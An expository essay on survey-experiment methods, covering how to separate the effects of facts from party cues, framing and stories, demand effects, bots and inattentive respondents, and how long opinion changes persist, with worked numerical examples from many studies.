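The combined effect of a fact and a party cue can look like motivated reasoning. Suppose a fact raises support for a policy by 4 points in both parties, and naming a Democratic official as its source adds 2 points among Democrats and subtracts 3 among Republicans. If the two effects add together, as Tappin and colleagues found, support rises by 6 points among Democrats and 1 among Republicans. Republicans responded to the fact exactly as Democrats did and only disliked the official, but their smaller increase could easily be mistaken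 for resistance to the fact.

Leaving out the source doesn't fully isolate a fact's effect, since people may guess where the fact came from or distrust it because no source is named. A safer design uses four groups, which receive the fact alone, the source's position alone, both, or neither. If that would take too many people, the researcher can name the same source in the treatment and control groups and vary only the fact. The difference between the groups then measures the fact's effect when it comes from that source, which may differ from its effect when it comes from another.

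## Telling the effect of information from the effect of framing

Even when researchers name the same source for everyone, they have to choose how to word the fact and what else to mention or leave out. Those choices can change answers even if nobody learns anything. If support for the estate tax rises after people read that few estates pay it, the new fact may have persuaded them, or the message may have made them think about who pays.

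Political scientists such as Slothuus use "framing" for two things. Equivalence framing states the same fact in different but logically equivalent words. Emphasis framing, also called issue framing, draws attention to one consideration rather than another.

### The same fact in other words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose to save 200 for certain. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain outcome.

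Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups had the same facts. The 50-point difference must therefore come from the wording, not from learning.

The main objection is that wording can "leak" information. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, give the example of sports analysts, who tend to quote a good team's wins and a bad team's losses. Suppose officials quote the share of failed water tests 60 percent of the time when failures have risen, and 30 percent of the time when they have fallen. Hearing the failure rate then doubles the odds that failures have risen, so worrying more is sensible. But an experiment assigns the wording at random, so the wording carries no information about the water, and respondents may reason well without learning anything true about the world.

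Sahn and colleagues measured how much the wording of facts about real problems changes people's reactions. In January 2020 they surveyed 3,510 American adults about access to hospitals, drinking water, high-school graduation and plastic in fish. Some people read that 80 percent of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate emergency care, and others read that 20 percent live too far away. Across the four issues, the negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, perceived seriousness by 0.48, worry by 0.47, and the priority people wanted government to give the problem by 0.28. These effects range from 0.16 to 0.36 standard deviations, larger than the 0.11 that Reynolds and colleagues found for telling people that a policy works.

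Wording had no such effect on support for policies. Other respondents read about a $10-billion-a-year proposal, described either as raising the share of people close enough to a hospital from 80 to 90 percent or as cutting the share too far away from 20 to 10 percent. Support was nearly identical under the two descriptions, both for this issue and for the other three.

Policy opinions can still depend on wording. Sahn and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by George Quattrone and Tversky in which people chose between two hypothetical policies with different rates of inflation and unemployment. When the description gave unemployment as 10 percent under one policy and 5 percent under the other, 64 percent chose the policy with less unemployment. When it gave employment as 90 and 95 percent, 46 percent chose that policy. The difference between 10 and 5 percent may look bigger than the difference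 between 90 and 95.

People rely less on wording when they have other information. In *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects* (2001), James Druckman told some participants in a version of the disease problem which party backed each programme. This greatly reduced the effect of the wording and often removed it. But the added information was a party cue, so the experiment doesn't show that policy facts would work equally well.

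### When emphasis carries facts

A shift caused by emphasis framing may involve learning. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people are more willing to allow when a story presents it as a matter of free speech rather than public safety. If readers already had both considerations in mind, the story only changed how much weight they gave to each. But a story about public safety might also mention that earlier rallies ended in violence, and a reader who didn't know that has learned a reason to ban this one. Druckman concludes that, with isolated exceptions, people use frames competently. A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) goes further, describing framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

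Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, expresses the difference between the effects of information and framing using a variant of the weighted sum. In this version, c is how strongly a consideration counts for or against a policy, and the weights don't have to add up to 1.

- Without treatment, the answer is 0.5c_A + 0.2c_B.
- After an emphasis frame, it is 0.8c_A + 0.2c_B.
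- After new information, it is 0.5c_A + 0.2c_B + 0.3c_C.

The frame changes the answer by 0.3c_A and the information changes it by 0.3c_C. If c_A and c_C are both 5, each treatment raises the answer by 1.5 points, and comparing either with an untreated group can't distinguish the two processes. Coppock adds that most real treatments both frame and inform. An emphasis frame usually includes some supporting facts, and a fact usually makes people think about its subject.

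Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus, who wrote the 2015 working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions*, have pressed this criticism hardest. They argue that the usual designs can't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of information. If they are right, many results that seem to show how easily people can be manipulated actually show people responding to something they didn't know.

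*News framing and public opinion* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2012), an experiment with 1,537 participants, gives this view some support. It examined whether a news frame changed opinion by changing the content of people's beliefs or the importance they attached to those beliefs. Both played a part, but changes in content were more prominent. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers randomly assigned the news story, not the changes in belief, so people whose beliefs changed may have differed in other ways from people whose beliefs didn't.

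The same problem affects the pooled evidence. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Psychologists conventionally define a medium effect as about half a standard deviation, which is several times the typical effect of a policy fact. But most framing research uses emphasis frames. Sahn and colleagues cite a count of 372 political framing experiments in which only 10 percent involved equivalence framing. A good deal of the average effect may therefore come from information. Framing experiments also often compare a message for a policy with one against it, which can make the measured effect about twice as large as comparing one message with no message.

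### Four ways to separate them

The most direct test gives every group the same facts and varies only the emphasis. For example, everyone might read that a rally will let an unpopular group speak and that the police expect fights. One version puts the speech in the headline and opening paragraph, and the other puts the fights there. If people read both facts and the two groups still answer differently, the emphasis caused the difference. The researcher has to check that people read both facts, perhaps with a short quiz afterwards, because those who stop at the headline will have learned different things depending on their version.

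A second approach uses an active control group, which receives a different true figure, as in the study of recession fears. Haaland and colleagues call a group that receives nothing a pure control group. With an active control, both groups have the subject in mind, so merely raising it can't explain the difference between them.

Comparing the treatment group with an active control group can also subtract some of the effect of learning. About one American estate in fifty paid the federal estate tax in 2000, compared with roughly one in a thousand in recent years. A person who thinks half of all estates pay will learn nearly as much from the old figure as from the new one. Suppose the new figure raises support for the tax by 10 points and the old figure by 9. A researcher whose only control group saw the old figure would report an effect of 1 point, even if correcting the mistake caused most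 of the increase in both groups. Adding a pure control group would reveal the 10-point effect, but its cause would still be uncertain.

Researchers can also estimate how much of the effect comes from attention alone by looking at people who already knew the fact. If supplying a figure raises support by 12 points among people who had it wrong and by 3 among people who had it right, a first guess is that attention accounts for 3 of the 12 points.

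That guess assumes that attention affects both groups equally, which may be false. People who know a lot about a tax have often thought about it before and may have firmer opinions. It is also hard to identify who already knew the fact. *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* reports that standard surveys overestimate how misinformed people are about the estate tax, so some of the "ignorant" group may have known the fact. Other people may have guessed correctly and been counted as knowing it.

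The last test is to add the opposing frame. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman first tested which arguments people found strong, then gave people different combinations of arguments about limiting urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. Equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, and a strong argument had more influence than a weak one even if people saw the weak one more often. Amsalem and Zoizner likewise found only small effects in experiments with competing frames.

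A reply can cancel the effect of an earlier message even if that effect came from information rather than emphasis, because two new facts that favour opposite sides can also cancel out. To test for emphasis, the reply should raise the consideration that the first message neglected, without adding facts or disputing the ones already given. It should undo much of the first message's effect if that message worked by drawing attention away from the consideration, and less if people changed their minds because of a new belief.

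### One estate in a thousand

The sentence "only one estate in a thousand pays the tax" is at least roughly true, and new to most people. It also draws their attention to how many estates pay and away from objections such as that the money was already taxed when people earned it, and the word "only" suggests what to conclude.

Information of this kind clearly changes opinions, as it did when Kuziemko and colleagues told people how few estates pay the estate tax. In two survey experiments reported in *Stories or Science?*, Sides (2016) found that correct information about who might have to pay the tax raised support for it. The information seemed at least as persuasive as arguments for or against the tax that appealed to values such as equality and fairness. Its effects were concentrated among conservatives and Republicans with lower incomes, who had the most reason to reconsider if they had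 opposed the tax because they feared having to pay it.

*Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* complicates this explanation. In the surveys it analyses, Republicans supported repealing the tax whether they were well or badly informed. Less informed Democrats supported repeal more than well-informed Democrats did, though most of the best informed in both parties still supported it. If Republicans in Sides's experiments changed their views because they learned the facts, well-informed Republicans might be expected to support the tax more than other Republicans do. They may know who pays the tax but seldom think about it, whereas Sides's respondents had just read about it. Well-informed Republicans may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that emphasis contributed.

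Calling the estate tax the "death tax" seems to matter less than the tax's opponents hoped. Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008) describes a 2002 wording experiment in which opposition to the "death tax" was not much greater than opposition to the "estate tax".

To see how the fact and the emphasis might combine, imagine a man who thinks ordinary families pay the tax. He rates it −4 on who pays and gives that a weight of 0.2. The correct figure would change his rating to +6, and dwelling on the matter would raise the weight to 0.5. If his other considerations stay the same, who pays contributes this much to his attitude:

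| | Doesn't dwell on who pays | Dwells on who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks ordinary families pay | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Knows that very few estates pay | +1.2 | +3.0 |

The sentence raises his support by 3.8 points, from −0.8 to +3.0. The fact alone would have raised it by 2.0 points, and the emphasis alone would have lowered it by 1.2, because he would have dwelt on a mistaken belief. Those two effects add up to only 0.8 points. The remaining 3.0 appear only when he gets both the fact and the emphasis, so they can't be attributed to either one.

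The share due to emphasis therefore depends on the order in which the two are added. Emphasis contributes −1.2 points if added before the fact and +1.8 if added after. Averaging the two orders, a convention borrowed from game theory, attributes 3.5 points to the fact and 0.3 to emphasis. A researcher using the test on people who already knew the fact might instead credit emphasis with 1.8 of the 3.8 points, nearly half, because those people would move from +1.2 to +3.0.

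An experiment with four groups can estimate all four numbers in the table. Everyone reads a fact sheet of the same length about the estate tax. Half of the sheets give the share of estates that pay the tax, and the other half give the year Congress created it. Separately, half of the sheets open by stating that the number of families who pay is the most important thing to consider, and the other half open with a neutral sentence. The researcher should use an earlier survey to ask people what share of estates they think pay, so that the question doesn't direct their attention just before they read, and should ask again after they give their opinion. The sample has to be large, because one of the main things to estimate is how the two treatments combine.

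Even then, reading the figure will make some people think more about who pays, whatever the opening sentence. Showing people the figure a week before asking their opinions would reduce this problem if attention fades faster than memory, as Coppock's model assumes.

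## Stories and statistics as ways of presenting evidence

Experiments suggest that whether a story or a statistic is more persuasive depends on the subject, on whether the researcher asks what people believe or what they intend to do, and on how much time passes before the question. Campaigners often assume that the story will be more persuasive. An opponent of the estate tax, for example, can answer the statistic that one estate in a thousand pays it with a story about a family that sold its farm to pay the bill.

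### What one case is worth

*Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014) defines anecdotal information as a description of one instance and statistical information as a numerical summary of many. The farm story and the estate figure fit these definitions but support opposite conclusions, so comparing them wouldn't be a fair test of format. A fair test would compare the figure with a story about a family that had feared the tax but owed nothing, and attribute both to the same source.

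Even then, the two aren't equally good evidence. Suppose a woman knows nothing about a restaurant and considers every possible share of good reviews equally likely. If she reads n randomly chosen reviews and k of them are good, her best estimate of the share of good reviews, assuming the restaurant has a great many, is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Before she reads any reviews, her estimate is 1/2. One good review raises it to 2/3, a big change only because she had no other evidence. If she already knows that 30 out of 100 reviews are good, her estimate is 31/102 = 30.4 percent. One more good review raises it only to 32/103 = 31.1 percent, so a story about one wonderful evening should hardly change it.

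The formula also assumes that the reviews are a random sample, but storytellers seldom choose their cases at random. If campaigners could have found a ruined farm family whether such families were common or rare, the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of how common they are. A single case can still prove that something is possible, and its details can suggest a cause that affects other cases. For example, if one table at a restaurant got stale fish, other tables probably did too.

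### Which form persuades more

In 1997 Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled 15 investigations and found that statistics were more persuasive than stories. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) looked at outcomes separately and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. It suggests this is because beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling.

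In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the subject wasn't health, or the problem affected other people.

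These two findings may partly be the same. Studies of intentions often ask people whether they will go for a medical test or give up a risky habit, which are also the subjects most likely to frighten them. Comparing studies can't easily separate the two explanations.

The 2014 experiments by Freling and colleagues give more direct evidence that emotion matters. In one, 293 people chose between two car-insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. Getting people more involved in the choice made them rely less on the colleague's experience, except when the researchers did so by making them feel vulnerable, which made them rely on it more.

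Studies of particular subjects also give mixed results. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local. Baesler (1997), in *Persuasive Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence*, tested three topics on 100 students and found that the more persuasive form varied by topic. The students considered statistics more scientific and less personal, but neither quality was related to how persuasive the messages were.

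Stories on their own have a moderate effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. If half the participants got the story, these correspond to about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect that Reynolds and colleagues found for evidence that a policy works. The two reviews covered different subjects and different kinds of message, so this doesn't mean that stories are three times as persuasive as statistics.

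### A day later

In most of these studies, participants answer questions right after the message. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) questioned participants twice, a day apart. They described three invented products, such as a restaurant, and asked how likely a randomly chosen review of each was to be positive. Every share of positive reviews was equally likely at the start, so the sensible first guess was 50 percent.

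Participants then read a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another product, they read a story, which said whether one randomly chosen review was positive and described the reviewer's experience in several sentences. They got no further information about the third. Accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30. The next day, 985 of them guessed again without being shown the information again.

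| | Story | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on the guess (percentage points) | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| Effect a day later (percentage points) | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Persistence | 68% | 27% |
| Participants who remembered the type of information and whether it was positive | 61% | 27% |

At first, people gave both kinds of evidence about the right weight. Someone who applied Bayes's rule perfectly and counted each story as a single review would have shifted their beliefs by 18.7 points for the stories and 22.0 for the statistics. The bias toward stories appeared only the next day, as people forgot the statistics faster. By then, only 7 percent could give the exact statistic, while 45 percent mentioned details from the story without prompting.

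Graeber and colleagues explain this with a model in which similar memories get in each other's way. Each pair of memories has a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). When someone tries to recall an experience, the chance of success is

1/(1 + the sum of its similarities to other memories)

Suppose a statistic has a similarity of 0.8 to each of two other memories from the experiment. The chance of recalling it is 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 38 percent. A story with distinctive details might have a similarity of only 0.2 to each of those memories, so the chance of recalling it is 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 71 percent. With no other memories, people would recall either the statistic or the story every time.

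Further experiments fit the model well. When participants saw only one product, stories and statistics lasted about equally well. With three and then six products, memory for statistics got much worse, but memory for stories stayed fairly steady. In another experiment, some participants who got bare numbers also had to imagine the content of a typical review. This gave them no new information, but it raised the effect a day later from 5.4 points to 7.3.

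Vividness seems to matter less than distinctiveness. People remembered 61 percent of stories whose tone matched the verdict and 49 percent of emotionally neutral stories, but only 27 percent of statistics.

A survey experiment that supplies one fact about foreign aid resembles the version with one product, so it may exaggerate how well people would remember the fact among all the other numbers in a week's news. But participants had no reason to care about the restaurants, and people might remember a surprising figure much longer if it concerns a policy they feel strongly about.

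### How stories change minds

Stories affect people immediately, which memory can't explain. One theory is that stories absorb readers, who then pay less attention to whether the message is right. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that people who felt more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied, even when they knew it was fiction. But readers who already sympathize with a story may get absorbed in it more easily, so this correlation doesn't show that absorption changed their beliefs.

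Another theory is that people argue back less against a story than against an open attempt to persuade them. That would be the opposite of what Edwards and Smith found for arguments, which people examined more closely when they disagreed with them. The theory is hard to test because researchers usually count readers' objections after the story, and readers the story has already persuaded will have fewer objections for that reason alone.

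Identification with a character has better experimental support. In 2012, Anneke de Graaf and colleagues varied which character's perspective a story was told from, and readers' attitudes shifted toward that character's side. Even here, a change of perspective can also give readers new information about the character's reasons.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether stories leave a mental picture that people can't easily discard. They gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on invented companies, either alone or with a story that supported it. They then told participants that some of the verdicts were about a different company and so were worthless as evidence. Participants almost completely disregarded the worthless verdicts given alone, which moved their guesses by about 1 percentage point, but those given with a story moved their guesses by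 4.2 points.

Stories with a neutral tone left no such extra effect, so tone seems to matter more for whether a story keeps its influence after a correction than for whether people remember it. When participants described the companies aloud, their tone of voice also followed the discredited stories about twice as strongly as the discredited verdicts. About a third of the extra effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them, so asking people whether an anecdote swayed them is unreliable.

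Stories may also make it harder for people to add up evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compared how people revised a probability in a story setting and in a standard laboratory task with an urn. In the story setting, 37 percent of participants were best described by Bayes's rule with occasional resets to 50 percent, which discard whatever the person had learned up to then. In the urn task, the share was 22 percent.

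### One risk in several formats

Statistics can also mislead, depending on how they are presented. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke over ten years from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. This is a relative reduction of 50 percent but an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so 1,000 people have to take the drug to prevent one stroke. A drug that lowers the risk from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 also cuts it by 50 percent, but it prevents 100 strokes among the same number of people.

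An advertisement that says only "50 percent" leaves out the starting risk, so readers can't tell these drugs apart or weigh the benefit against side effects. If the first drug causes serious bleeding in 3 people out of 1,000, it harms three people for every one it helps.

In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues pooled 35 studies of these formats for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. People found a treatment 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive when they read the relative reduction in risk instead of the absolute one, although they understood the two about equally well. That is a large effect for a change of format, and it arises partly because the relative reduction omits the baseline risk.

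The choice can also affect behaviour. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues described in 2007 how British officials warned in 1995 that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

Natural frequencies, which are counts of people out of a definite group, make some calculations much easier. Suppose 1 percent of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80 percent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. Most people badly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. A woman with a positive scan therefore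 has an 8/(8 + 95) chance of having cancer, or about 8 percent. In a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, students given problems like this reasoned correctly 46 percent of the time with natural frequencies and 16 percent with percentages.

An icon array shows the same counts as a grid of small figures, with the affected people in a different colour. For the stroke drug, one grid of 1,000 figures would have two coloured figures and the other would have one, making it hard to overlook the 998 people who would have been fine without the drug. Decision aids for patients often use such grids. They can also reduce the influence of anecdotes. In a 2005 experiment by Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel, patients' stories influenced people's choice between two heart treatments much less when a grid and a short quiz reinforced the success rates.

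People who write health leaflets, or prompt language models to persuade through storytelling, may have to choose between a message that people will remember and one that gives them an accurate idea of the risk. In a 2023 policy brief, Graeber and colleagues recommend pairing statistics with anecdotes that fit them. They also suggest using statistics when people are about to act and stories when they will act later.

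A representative anecdote is easy to find when most cases turn out alike and the usual outcome is interesting. It is harder to find one for the stroke drug. The typical patient took a pill every day for ten years and had no stroke, but she would not have had one without the drug either. A story about the one patient in 1,000 who avoided a stroke because of the drug would be much easier to remember, but it would give readers a much worse idea of their own chances.

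## Whether the measured changes are real, and how long they last

Most survey experiments ask for people's opinions within minutes of giving them a fact. A change measured that soon could last for years or disappear within a week. It also might not reflect a change of mind, because people sometimes answer differently for reasons unrelated to what they think about the policy.

The best-known of these reasons is the demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. The supplied fact is a hint about that answer, and only the treatment group gets it, so the difference between the groups can look like persuasion.

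### Announcing the expected answer

Researchers can't observe how much of an effect comes from such hints, but they can give a blatant hint and measure how much it changes people's answers. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments that did this, with about 19,000 participants and eleven standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing between risky bets and doing tedious work. The researchers told some participants that they expected people with these instructions to give, invest or work more than normal, and told others that they expected less. If the hints in an ordinary experiment are weaker than these, the average answer people would give without any hint lies between the two groups' averages.

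The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and for most tasks the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. It was smallest for work without performance pay and largest, at 0.29, for people deciding how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it. Other participants read that they would do the researchers a favour by giving, investing or working more (or less). This stronger message produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations. Many people will evidently change their behaviour if a researcher asks them to, but they respond much less when they only learn what the researcher expects.

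The same announcements can put limits on a treatment effect. Suppose support for aid averages 54 out of 100 among people who read the budget figure and 50 in the control group. With the announcements, the treatment group averages 55 or 53 and the control group 51 or 49, depending on the announcement. The effect without demand is then between 53 − 51 = 2 points and 55 − 49 = 6 points. If the measured effect had been 1 point instead of 4, the range would have been −1 to 3, and demand could explain the whole effect.

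De Quidt and colleagues consider typical demand effects modest, but the effects of most policy facts are also modest. Telling people that a policy works raises support by about 0.11 standard deviations. If announcements produced the average gap of 0.13 in both groups, the lower limit for this effect on support would be about −0.02. This is a worst case, because it assumes an ordinary survey pushes the two groups in opposite directions as strongly as an explicit announcement would. Behaviour in economic games may also be a poor guide to answers about policy.

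Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested political surveys for demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers expect. They repeated five earlier designs with more than 12,000 participants and randomly told some of them what the researchers expected to find. The designs included a news article about free speech, a welfare recipient who had been unlucky, and a job applicant whose name suggested that he was white or Black. For the job applicant, some participants read that the researchers expected white names to do better because of historical advantages, while others read that they expected the opposite because companies wanted to diversify. Telling participants what the researchers expected had modest effects, and even paying them to answer that way didn't consistently produce a demand effect.

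Gaurav Sood's less comforting explanation for these results, discussed in the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that participants may not read the instructions properly and so can't act on what the researcher wants. Demand effects might then be larger among people who read carefully. The effects of information might be too, because a person who misses the instructions could easily miss the information as well.

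None of the five designs simply gave people a figure about a policy. The study of recession fears comes closer because it supplied real economic forecasts. Haaland and colleagues report that telling participants the expected answer had only a moderate effect there too.

### Hiding the purpose and raising the stakes

Researchers can also design a study to give respondents less opportunity or reason to please them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

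In an obfuscated follow-up, the researcher asks the same people for their opinions again in a survey that looks unrelated to the first. Haaland and Roth did this after showing people research on low-skilled immigration. They used a market-research company whose members regularly get survey invitations, and the invitation to the second survey mentioned only its pay and expected length. The second survey had a different consent form, started with background questions, as a new survey would, and covered unrelated subjects before immigration. People who don't see the connection have no reason to give the answer they thought the first researcher wanted. But if the effect has disappeared by then, the researcher can't tell whether opinions never really changed or the change faded.

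Some researchers ask people to sign an anonymous online petition. A list question also hides individual answers. Half the sample reports how many of three harmless statements they agree with, and the other half does the same for those three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, although the researcher can't tell who they are.

Donations make insincere answers costly, but the cost can be very small. In the German experiment on information campaigns, Blesse and colleagues let each respondent divide 50 euros between themselves and the World Inequality Lab, a research institute. They carried out the decisions of only 20 respondents, chosen at random from a sample of 3,066, so giving away all 50 euros cost a respondent about 33 cents on average. They also offered a subscription to the institute's newsletter, which 22 percent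 of the control group accepted.

The best protection against respondents giving the answers they think researchers want is to record what they do outside the survey, such as whether they vote or sell their homes, especially if they don't know they are in an experiment. Researchers can also disguise the treatment, for example by asking people to proofread the text that contains the fact, or ask respondents what they think the study is about. In an experiment on light bulbs, people in the same group guessed very different purposes, so any wish to help the researchers would probably have pushed their answers in different directions.

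Experimenter demand is still a serious concern for sensitive subjects, where people may care more about what the researcher thinks of them. It is also a concern in face-to-face studies, which the evidence from anonymous online surveys doesn't cover. Haaland and colleagues cite a study in which respondents' reported beliefs were related to what their interviewers knew. In laboratory games in Sierra Leone, the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave. Even online, people asked directly whether they trust the information they have just read may say yes out of politeness.

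### Anchors, reminders and earlier answers

People's estimates can move toward a number they have just seen, even when their beliefs haven't changed. A respondent who reads that aid takes 1 percent of the budget may give a lower answer to the next numerical question, even one about something else. To test for this numerical anchoring, researchers can show some people an irrelevant number and see whether their estimates move toward it. They can also ask about the belief on a different scale, or in words instead of figures. Anchoring soon wears off, so it is unlikely to explain an effect that remains several weeks later.

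Priming, the extra attention people give to a subject after reading about it, also fades with time. Researchers can wait for it to pass or use an active control group.

Respondents' wish to seem consistent can hide an effect or create one. Someone who says at the start of a survey that she wants aid cut may stick to that answer after learning the true figure. Someone who has just written that aid takes 1 percent may feel obliged to oppose cuts. A later survey that asks only about the policy reduces this pressure.

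Despite this risk, many researchers ask for people's opinions both before and after the treatment, because it makes an experiment much more precise. If the correlation between the two answers is r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the variance falls to 36 percent of its original size, so an experiment that would have needed 1,600 people per group needs only 576.

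In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston ran six experiments to test whether asking the same question before and after the treatment distorts the results. They concluded that researchers can largely dismiss worries about priming, consistency and demand, and recommended this design whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports that 198 works had cited their study by January 2025, 88 of which did so only to justify using such a design. But it notes that all six experiments used convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. People who rarely answer surveys may be more likely to remember their first answer and stick to it. Researchers can check for distortion in a particular experiment by asking the earlier question to only a randomly chosen half of the sample and comparing the treatment effect in the two halves.

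A before-and-after design still needs a control group that answers both times, which KFF's poll on foreign aid lacked.

### Careless, missing and automated respondents

Inattention usually makes effects look smaller. If a fifth of the sample clicks at random, a true effect of 5 points will appear as 4. Attention checks help researchers find these respondents. Blesse and colleagues told people to select "orange" when asked for the colour of the sky. They found no sign that inattention explained why their news about information campaigns did not change support for such campaigns.

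Such a check is safest before the treatment. If it comes afterwards, the treatment may affect who passes, and dropping those who fail can make the groups differ even though assignment was random.

Dropout can cause the same problem. Say each group contains 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a policy, and a message in favour of it persuades nobody but annoys 10 opponents so much that they leave the study. Support among those who remain is 50 out of 90, or 56 percent, compared with 50 percent in the control group, so the researcher would report a 6-point effect that doesn't exist.

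Comparing dropout rates would reveal this difference, but groups with equal dropout rates can still differ. If 10 supporters also left the control group, perhaps because they found the survey dull without the message, support there would be 40 out of 90, or 44 percent. The dropout rates would then be equal, but the false effect would grow to 11 points. Researchers therefore also compare the age, party, earlier opinions and other traits of the people who remain, though the groups may still differ in something nobody measured.

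Bots fill in some online surveys to collect the payment. A simple bot that answers at random dilutes an effect, as a careless person does. Haaland and colleagues recommend including a test in which respondents identify distorted pictures, and at least two open questions, which respondents must answer in their own words. Simple bots often answer open questions with nonsense or repeat the same answer.

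Language models make open questions a weaker check, because they can write varied and sensible answers. They could also exaggerate the measured effect, because a model might use the supplied fact in every later answer. If people move 4 points and a tenth of the sample is models that move 20, the measured effect is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 points.

Blesse and colleagues looked for bots in their 2025 survey with a "honey pot", a question that is in the web page's code but doesn't appear on the screen. It caught bots in trial runs but none in the survey itself, which suggests that programs that read a page's code weren't a problem. It couldn't have caught a person who copied the visible questions into a chatbot, or a program that worked from an image of the screen.

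### What is left after days or months

Coppock measured persistence in 18 experiments, 15 of them on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He gave people arguments, facts, party endorsements or differently worded questions, and asked for their opinions again about ten days later. On average, 44 percent of the immediate effect remained. Large immediate effects were no more likely to last than small ones.

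He had predicted that the effects of new information would last longer than those of treatments that mainly remind people of a consideration they already had. On average, 58 percent of the effect remained for treatments he expected to last, 34 percent for an intermediate group, and 18 percent for those he expected to fade. Social-scientific evidence about the death penalty kept 93 percent of its effect, while the effect of framing gun control as a matter of safety or rights disappeared.

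The contrast between these averages depends heavily on two experiments, because Coppock gave more weight to more precise results. By his published figures, an experiment with newspaper opinion articles accounts for about 70 percent of the weight in the 58 percent average, and one that told people what economists agree on accounts for about 85 percent of the weight in the 18 percent average. He registered in advance his prediction that the economists' views would have only a fleeting effect, reasoning that the message more or less told people which answer was correct. But the message also gave them new information. Moving that experiment to the group whose effects he expected to last would change the averages to roughly 46 and 37 percent, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

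The experiment with opinion articles also provides the best evidence on what happens after ten days. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited about 3,570 people from Mechanical Turk and gave each person either one of five libertarian articles or nothing. The articles were about the flat tax (by Rand Paul), rail funding, climate change, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Everyone then answered questions on all five subjects.

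Each article moved opinion on its own subject by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, and had little effect on the other subjects. Among 2,181 policy professionals, who read four of the articles, the effects ranged from almost nothing for veterans' health care to 0.79 points for Wall Street. The researchers put the typical effect at about half a point.

In the online sample, 52 percent of the effect remained after 10 days and 50 percent after 30. If it had kept halving every 10 days, only 12.5 percent would have remained after 30. Some respondents read another article during the second survey, which should have disrupted any attempt to repeat what they thought the researchers wanted, but this made almost no difference. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the respondents and employed two of the researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the articles, but the researchers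 had registered most of their analyses in advance and were free to publish whatever they found.

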